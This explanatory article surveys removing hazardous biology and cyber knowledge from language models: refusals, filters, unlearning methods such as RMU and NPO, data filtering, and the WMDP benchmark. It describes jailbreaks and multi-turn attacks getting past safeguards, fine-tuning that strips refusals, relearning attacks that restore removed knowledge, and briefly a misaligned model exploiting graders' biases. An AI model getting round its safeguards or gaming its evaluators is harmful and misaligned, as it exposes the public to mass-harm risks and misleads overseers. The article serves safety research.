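# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models: why misuse researchers value it and others doubt it

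## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model means changing the model, or the text it learns from, so that it cannot supply information that would materially help someone cause mass harm. This information is mostly about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some AI safety researchers value removal as a protection against misuse, because a person who tricks a model into cooperating gains little if the model lacks useful knowledge. Others think the knowledge comes back too easily for removal to matter, or that the main danger is an AI's aims rather than what it knows.

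### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the text it should have produced and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The model's knowledge of viruses is spread across these weights and mixed with its knowledge of everything else, so engineers can't look up an entry on influenza and delete it.

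A model acquires most of this knowledge during pretraining, the long first run in which it processes a large part of the public internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a pretraining run takes in billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained "base model" into something people can use, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter training run on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will assist doctors. Developers fine-tune models during post-training, but anyone else who holds the weights can fine-tune them too, usually for a small fraction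 of the original cost.

### Four ways to withhold an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily between people, and the chatbot was pretrained on many virology papers. The developer could have prepared for this question in four ways.

The most common way to keep a model from sharing hazardous knowledge, such as dangerous virology, is to train it to refuse. During post-training, the developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The virology stays in the weights, though, and users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Bengio and colleagues describe one public exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. When developers train against the attacks they know about, attackers look for new ones.

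Screening uses a separate program, outside the model, that reads the user's question before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. The filter is part of the product rather than the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that may contain filters, and GPT-5 is one of the models inside it. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though they require extra computing and are somewhat vulnerable to deliberate attack. With a good filter in place, the virus question can be blocked even if the model would have answered it.

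Unlearning changes the trained model itself so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer assembles a forget set, which might hold papers on making pathogens more transmissible, and a retain set of material the model should still handle as well as before, such as ordinary biology. If a user then jailbreaks the model, it should no longer have the hazardous knowledge to reveal.

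Knowledge has been removed from a language model when the information is no longer in its weights, and only suppressed when the information is still there but the model does not normally use it. A model might answer a question about a virus with gibberish and still hold the virology in a form that a little more training would restore. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that neither a refusal nor a change to the weights establishes removal. Researchers use these terms loosely. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define unlearning as training meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities and, one sentence later, call it a way of removing them.

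The remaining option is never to teach the model the material, which data filtering attempts by removing chosen documents from the training data before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning biology useful for both beneficial and harmful work. The models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, so someone who pastes a paper about the virus into the chat may still get help. Filtering is also hard to do well, since the developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents and commit to the result before an expensive training run. A related technique, knowledge localisation, keeps the material in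 the data but trains the model to store what it learns from it in particular parameters, which the developer can later delete.

### Open-weight and closed models

How useful any of these safeguards is depends on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Some companies offer an arrangement in between, letting customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface without giving them the weights.

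A model loses most of its protection once someone downloads it. That person can run it without the filter and train away the refusals with a short fine-tuning run, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Whether the model can still answer the virus question then depends on what its weights contain, so protection for open-weight models has to come almost entirely from unlearning and data filtering.

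For a closed model, unlearning is one more layer of defence behind refusals and filters. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a defence against malicious use in this setting. The paper considers an adversary who jailbreaks a commercial model, or uses its fine-tuning interface to add hazardous knowledge, and a company that runs unlearning on the model before serving it. The company therefore makes the last change to the model, but when the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can attempt a relearning attack, a short training run meant to restore the removed knowledge. The same unlearning method could be adequate for a company serving a closed model and nearly worthless after a public release. People who disagree about whether unlearning "works" sometimes have different kinds of release in mind.

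The distinction matters more because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. A hazardous ability that appears in a closed model this year may well appear in an open-weight one next year. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, which would give them the same access as an open-weight release, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

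### How unlearning came from privacy law to pathogens

Unlearning began as a way to honour people's requests to delete their data. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links under the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court. In 2015, Cao and Yang observed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence from the models trained on it. They were also concerned with security. If an attacker slips misleading samples into the training data of a malware detector, the detector has to forget them before anyone can trust it again. Retraining one such detector from scratch without a polluted sample took more than a day. Cao and Yang's method stored the model as a small number of sums over the training data, so it could forget a sample in less than a second by subtracting the sample's share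 from each sum.

This work gave the field a precise definition of success, which Xu and colleagues set out formally. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence is to be removed. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce different weights. Unlearning is exact if the edited weights have the same probability distribution as the weights that the same training procedure would produce without the forget set. Matching a retrained model's answers to some list of test questions is not enough.

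Retraining from scratch meets this standard by construction, but it is far too expensive for a large language model. Lizzo and Heck (2026) recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* that the early shortcuts also fail at that scale, partly because several of them require the developer to have organised training around later deletion from the start. Researchers turned to approximate methods and also found more uses for unlearning. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) lists copyright, biased or outdated information and poisoned data among the later uses. Li and colleagues then applied the idea to weapons-related knowledge and published WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for that knowledge.

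A person who asks for their data to be deleted can identify the records, but nobody can identify every document from which a model learned how viruses spread. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit some of the documents that contributed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, go further and argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it retained. For the same reason, they consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning. If they are right, a developer could meet the exact standard by producing the model that would have resulted without the forget set, and that model might still piece together an answer to the virus question from textbooks that no one thought to include.

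### Two concerns and three positions

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI, as when the person asking about the virus wants a weapon and the model complies. Misalignment is harm from an AI that pursues aims its developers did not want, and it can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues separate the two in their catalogue of risks, listing biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control over an AI under malfunctions.

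Researchers who worry chiefly about misuse tend to value removal. Li and colleagues argue that refusals fail under attack, but that even a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. This argument holds only if the knowledge is gone and the attacker could not easily get it elsewhere. Li and colleagues present removal as one measure among several. They also accept that it will deprive legitimate users of some knowledge, and suggest that companies could give approved virologists and security professionals the unrestricted model.

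Removing knowledge mostly doesn't address the concerns of researchers who worry chiefly about misalignment. A model that has acquired unwanted aims would still have them after losing its knowledge of virology, along with its other means of pursuing them. Barez and colleagues are not writing on behalf of these researchers, but they supply one premise of the argument. In their view, a model's values emerge from all of its knowledge and abilities, so nobody can reliably correct those values by removing particular pieces of knowledge.

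Critics who hold the third position want the knowledge removed but don't believe it has been. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example with an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters. A well-known unlearning method cut the model's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. Fine-tuning on one part of the forget set then raised the score on the other part back to 54.6%. Such tests are most relevant to open-weight models, since the attacker has to be able to train the model.

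Many people don't fit neatly into any of these positions. Xiao and colleagues are trying to repair unlearning, and their best combination of techniques held the score to 31.6% after the same attack. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance*, which makes a case for data filtering, and the paper by Barez and colleagues on what unlearning cannot do. Barez and colleagues also suggest that developers could try to use unlearning against misalignment, by removing a model's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge about its own developers, training and deployment. Some language models have a degree of this knowledge, and a model with bad aims might exploit it, for example by appealing to the known biases of the people who grade its answers.

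## Why misuse researchers want hazardous knowledge removed

Researchers who worry chiefly about misuse rest their case for removal on four premises:

1. Some people who would like to carry out a devastating attack don't manage it, because they lack the knowledge or skill.
2. A language model can supply what they lack.
3. Attackers can get round refusals and filters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip them off.
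4. A model cannot reveal knowledge it does not hold.

If all four are true, removal prevents some attacks that the other safeguards would not stop. Most of the disagreement is over the first two, which are claims about attackers, laboratories and computer networks rather than about machine learning.

The best-known statement of the argument is in the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues, which cites a 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems for the fourth premise. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both papers. Stella Biderman, who runs the research group EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, applies the same reasoning to training data. According to *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), she had long wondered whether developers could stop an AI from helping with a biological weapon by never teaching it how.

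### Does missing knowledge hold attackers back?

Li and colleagues divide the route to a biological weapon into stages. An attacker chooses an agent, finds its design, builds it, tests it and revises the design until it works. An AI could help at any stage where the attacker would otherwise get stuck. Yet Li and colleagues describe most of what they ask about the building stage as "knowledge that a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". If so, most people who get stuck at that stage do not lack facts, and removing those facts from a chatbot would hardly hinder an attacker with a search engine.

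Many biologists think the real obstacle is practical skill, or tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down. Some scientists told the *New York Times* that making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article.

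Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for the biosecurity group SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because describing the path in detail would itself be hazardous.

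Their reply does not clearly help the case for removal, since they also stress that training material is abundant and easy to find. If a determined novice can learn the techniques from journals and protocol databases, removing the same material from a chatbot only adds back the time and frustration the chatbot would have saved. Li and colleagues could accept this. Frustration probably ends many attempts, and they worry that an AI able to troubleshoot problems would make attempts more frequent.

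In computer security, skill is more clearly the obstacle, because an attacker needs no laboratory or pathogen. According to Li and colleagues, the hardest part of an attack is often finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it, which can take years. Once someone packages that code as a tool, much less skilled people can use it.

### Can a model supply it?

Novices with AI models do far better on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models from 2025 with novices restricted to the internet, on tasks that took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who could use the internet but no models were scored on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with models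 beat them on three. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study was small, with 10 participants from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds, and everyone knew whether they had a model.

Laboratory work gave different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Both groups received safety training but no protocols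 or instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

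The trial is weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few finished that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real attempt, since nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The companies' safety filters were off, so they can't explain the small effect. Participants may have used the models badly, since they had four hours of training and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

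The most important limit is the age of the models. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only on day 28. Several generations of models have been released since. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

A reanalysis suggests that this limit matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back through the participants' chats and notebooks in a project by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Before starting the DNA task at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the problem seemed to be poor bench skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had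 requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

That figure may overstate the novices' ability, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that some of the failures came from the models' advice, which was often wrong in mid-2025, and not only from poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, but they assessed only the quality of the advice and did not test the newer models with novices.

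Biosecurity experts who test chatbots shared some of the answers with the *New York Times* in April 2026. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though the companies acknowledged continuing risks. OpenAI nonetheless rates its GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* notes that GPT-5 received the same rating at its launch in 2025, when OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. The rating is a precaution and does not measure how much the model helps.

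Anthropic gave more detail in September 2026, when it disclosed five cases in which it had stopped users whose work could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of serious dual-use research linked to states of concern. These users seem closer to the trained people Lentzos has in mind than to the novices in the trial. They can also read the scientific literature without a chatbot, so removing the knowledge from models would probably slow them less than it would slow novices.

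Experts who have tested chatbots are more alarmed than the companies that make them. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company when it told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. SFist adds that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer and co-author of the WMDP paper, received detailed answers that combined science with strategic planning. Such experts can tell whether an answer is plausible, but neither account shows that a novice could have carried out the plan. Police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to research how to make the poison ricin, but Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

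The evidence for this premise is stronger in computer security, where a model can write the attack as well as describe it. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can mount attacks that would have been impossible a year earlier. It is a news report on a company's own case studies, not a controlled comparison. It is a separate question whether a developer could remove attack skills from a model without damaging its general programming ability.

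### Getting round refusals and filters

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the networking company Cisco. They compared single harmful requests with conversations in which the attacker keeps adapting over several turns, a turn being one message and its reply. Single requests succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations between 8% and 88%, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave figures for individual models, including these four:

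| Model | Success with a single request | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |

The spread between models suggests that a developer's effort matters, but an attacker who fails five times out of six with Claude Opus 4.6 can try again. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that in an earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, attacks made through conversation, with no need to alter the weights, succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time.

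These figures cover harmful requests in general. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported tests closer to the misuse argument. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives a success rate of 88% in its headline, but that number appears to come from the May study of general requests. Digital Trends gives no success rate for the biology tests and does not separate refusals from filters, so the tests show that the combined safeguards can fail but not how often.

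Ordinary users have also found gaps in models' safeguards. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, and the company suspended the accounts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

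Tighter safeguards would block more of these requests, but also more of the legitimate ones. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, and that OpenAI executives were reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug developers rely on the answers.

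An attacker with an open-weight model can remove both safeguards without having to trick the model in conversation. Closed models are also vulnerable if the company sells fine-tuning. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qiusi Zhan and others on removing GPT-4's protections this way.

The third premise is the best supported of the first three, but the failure of refusals and filters does not by itself make removal the right response. Anthropic concluded from its September cases that companies need to verify users through their accounts and institutions and retain enough data to spot misuse. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND wants several layers of protection, including restricted access, screening of the materials an attacker would need, and detection of misuse. Verifying users works only when a company runs the model, which excludes open models, but Li and colleagues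 concede that their unlearning method does not stop people from restoring the knowledge in those models either.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

The fourth premise is almost self-evident. But it is hard to tell whether a model has a piece of knowledge, and whether it could work out what it doesn't know or read it in a document the user supplies. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, to measure what a model knows. One version of their paper reports 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Another reports 4,157, more than half of them on cybersecurity and only 412 on chemistry.

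Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They came from a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities. The writers first set out how an AI might help at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

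A public exam on making weapons could itself help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked instead about precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making existing viruses more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones, and they expect a model that loses knowledge of the first to lose much of its knowledge of the second. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety, which a model ought to keep. Domain experts then flagged sensitive questions for exclusion. Two more experts checked each question in biology and chemistry, the areas of most concern, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls.

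Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps for making a weapon. Hong and colleagues' trial supports the second point. They chose the models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, but only four of the 77 people who used them completed the central tasks.

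A low score on a multiple-choice exam is less reassuring after unlearning, because unlearning may only have suppressed the knowledge. The exam also leaves out much of what an attacker might want from a model, such as hours of help with a failed experiment, although some of the biology questions cover troubleshooting.

Li and colleagues made one direct check of whether WMDP tracks more dangerous knowledge. While writing the biology questions, they had set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, on both the public and the private questions before and after unlearning with an early version of RMU, the method they published alongside the benchmark. Each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and both scores fell after unlearning. But both sets of questions were written through the same process,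 and the biology forget set consisted of papers that the writers had used to produce WMDP questions. If the private questions drew on the same papers, the check provides little evidence about hazardous biology from other sources.

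## How a trained model is edited to forget

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, is one of several ways to make a trained model forget. Almost all of them are forms of fine-tuning. The developer chooses a loss function, a formula that sums up the model's behaviour in a single number, and fine-tunes the model in small steps to lower that number. The loss for unlearning usually has two parts:

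$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model does better on the retain set, or stays closer to how it behaved before the edit. The developer sets α, which controls how much the retain loss counts.

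### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss runs training backwards. Suppose the forget set contains a question *x* with the answer *y*, and write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to *y* after reading *x*. Training lowers −log π_θ(y|x), which raises the probability of the answer. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

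Here 𝔼 means the average over the forget set D_F. Lowering this loss pushes the probability of each answer towards zero, which researchers hope will roughly undo what the model learned from the forget set.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model about all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Because no other text mentions these people, researchers can create the ideal result for comparison by teaching a fresh copy of the model about only the authors it should remember. Unlearning succeeds if a statistical test detects no difference between the two models' answers.

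Gradient ascent came closest to the ideal model within a few steps, at the sixth step when the task was to forget two authors. After that, the model lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish. This also moved it further from the ideal model, which gives fluent wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early would avoid it, but they found no pattern in when to stop, and adding a retain loss did not reliably prevent it.

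The collapse follows from the loss formula. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can always lower the loss further, however thoroughly the model has forgotten. The training steps don't shrink either. In a simple classifier, an example the model has already forgotten still changes the weights about as much at each step as it did before, so the model drifts from its starting point at a steady speed.

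### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, puts a floor under the loss. It comes from a method of post-training in which people compare two answers and the model learns to favour the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues treat each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, which gives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

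Here *r* is the model's current probability for the answer, π_θ(y|x), divided by π_ref(y|x), the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same answer. The developer chooses β, a positive number. The 1 inside the logarithm creates the floor, because the logarithm falls towards log 1, which is zero, as the model's probability for the answer falls towards zero.

Each example in the forget set now pushes on the weights as it would under gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor:

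$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and W is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β set to 1, W drops to about 0.18 once the probability of the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth, so forgotten examples almost stop affecting the weights. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that the drift under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, far more slowly than under gradient ascent.

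On TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss passed the test for forgetting 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a heavier retain loss, it passed even at 90%. The retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the usual form of an answer while the forget loss removes the facts, so the model gives the kind of wrong answer an uninformed model would give.

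TOFU is an easier test than removing weapons-related knowledge. The model learned about the fictitious authors from 4,000 questions and answers in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a model picks up virology from many documents throughout pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also left testing with adversarial prompts to future work.

### RMU: scrambling what passes between layers

Gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For every token (a word or part of a word), a layer produces a long list of these numbers, which we can treat as a point or a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. RMU changes the weights so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations in the middle of the network.

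The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks a layer, ℓ, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
2. The developer draws a random vector **u** with as many entries as the layer has activations. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), each entry comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and **u** has length 1. The direction stays the same throughout unlearning.
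3. The model reads text from the forget set. The forget loss is the squared distance between its activations at layer ℓ and the target *c***u**, where *c* is a positive number that sets how far from zero the target lies.
4. The model and its frozen copy both read text from the retain set. The retain loss is the squared distance between their activations at layer ℓ.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ to lower the combined loss, and repeats from step 3 with new text.

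Written out, with h_θ(x) for the activations at layer ℓ of the model being changed and h_0(x) for those of the frozen copy, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_R}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

D_R is the retain set, and the double bars denote length. Every token of hazardous text has the same target, so the later layers receive much the same signal whether the text is about influenza or anthrax, and they have little information to build an answer from. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, so the later layers, which RMU doesn't alter, can still use them. Changing only three layers also saves enough memory to make the method practical for larger models.

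The right value of *c* is hard to guess because activations differ in size between layers and models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that a variant called Adaptive RMU sets *c* based on the length of the original model's activations on the forget text.

The first version of the WMDP paper used a method called CUT, in which Li and colleagues tried to steer the model towards behaving like a novice. They gave the model one prompt describing it as a novice at a topic such as penetration testing and another describing it as an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. They then trained the model to shift its activations on forget text in the resulting direction. RMU later simplified this by using a random direction, and kept the rest of the design.

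CUT produced the scores below. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and MT-Bench measures conversational ability. Random guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and WMDP.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
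| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

An earlier method built on gradient ascent did much worse on Zephyr-7B. It left the biology score at 59.5% and cut the conversation score to 1.00.

The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, and scores on college biology and computer science changed little, but scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, so nothing in training specifically preserved introductory virology. They had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but the method worked better when the retain and forget sets were very different, since training on similar text can restore the knowledge being removed. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

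The researchers also tested whether the unlearned model still held the hazardous knowledge. A probe, a small classifier trained to pick the right answer from the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated jailbreak search broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. That search used just two questions, and neither test let the attacker change the weights.

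RMU can also reduce a model's general knowledge far more than it did in early tests. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, the biology score fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, and the MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. The different model and settings may explain much of the gap with the early results, and a developer would have to search for settings that do less damage.

### Rehearsing the attack

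Anyone who holds the weights can try to reverse these changes with a relearning attack, and the methods that follow try to make such an attack slower or less productive. One approach is to simulate the attack while training the model. The best-known example is TAR, from a 2025 paper by Rishub Tamirisa and others on tamper-resistant safeguards. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous material as an attacker would, and checks how much ability it regains. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, the loss is:

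$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *a* is a simulated attack drawn from a collection, a(θ) denotes the weights that the attack produces, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. The resistance loss is high when the attacked copy does well at the hazardous task. Each training step requires extra compute for a short fine-tuning run, and the training covers only the kinds of attack in the collection.

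### Flat regions of the loss

A model's loss can be pictured as a landscape, with a height for every setting of the weights. Fine-tuning moves downhill, faster where the slope is steeper. Researchers have tried to use flat regions in two ways.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights at which the model's forgetting survives small changes. At each step it finds the small change to the weights that would most weaken the forgetting, then lowers the forget loss at those changed weights. The model should then still be unable to answer after a short fine-tuning run. Chongyu Fan and others applied SAM to unlearning in 2025. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, SAM gave inconsistent improvements and often reduced general ability.

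The other approach flattens the attacker's own landscape. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, train the model so that fine-tuning on harmful data starts on a plateau, where each step gains little. They call this immunisation and their method BECON. Its plateau loss is, in simplified form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|}\right)$$

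L_H is the loss that the attacker wants to lower, ∇L_H is its gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and ρ is the length of the step. The formula measures how much an attacker would gain from one step in the best direction, and training makes that gain small. The full method gives more weight to the examples from which the attacker would gain most.

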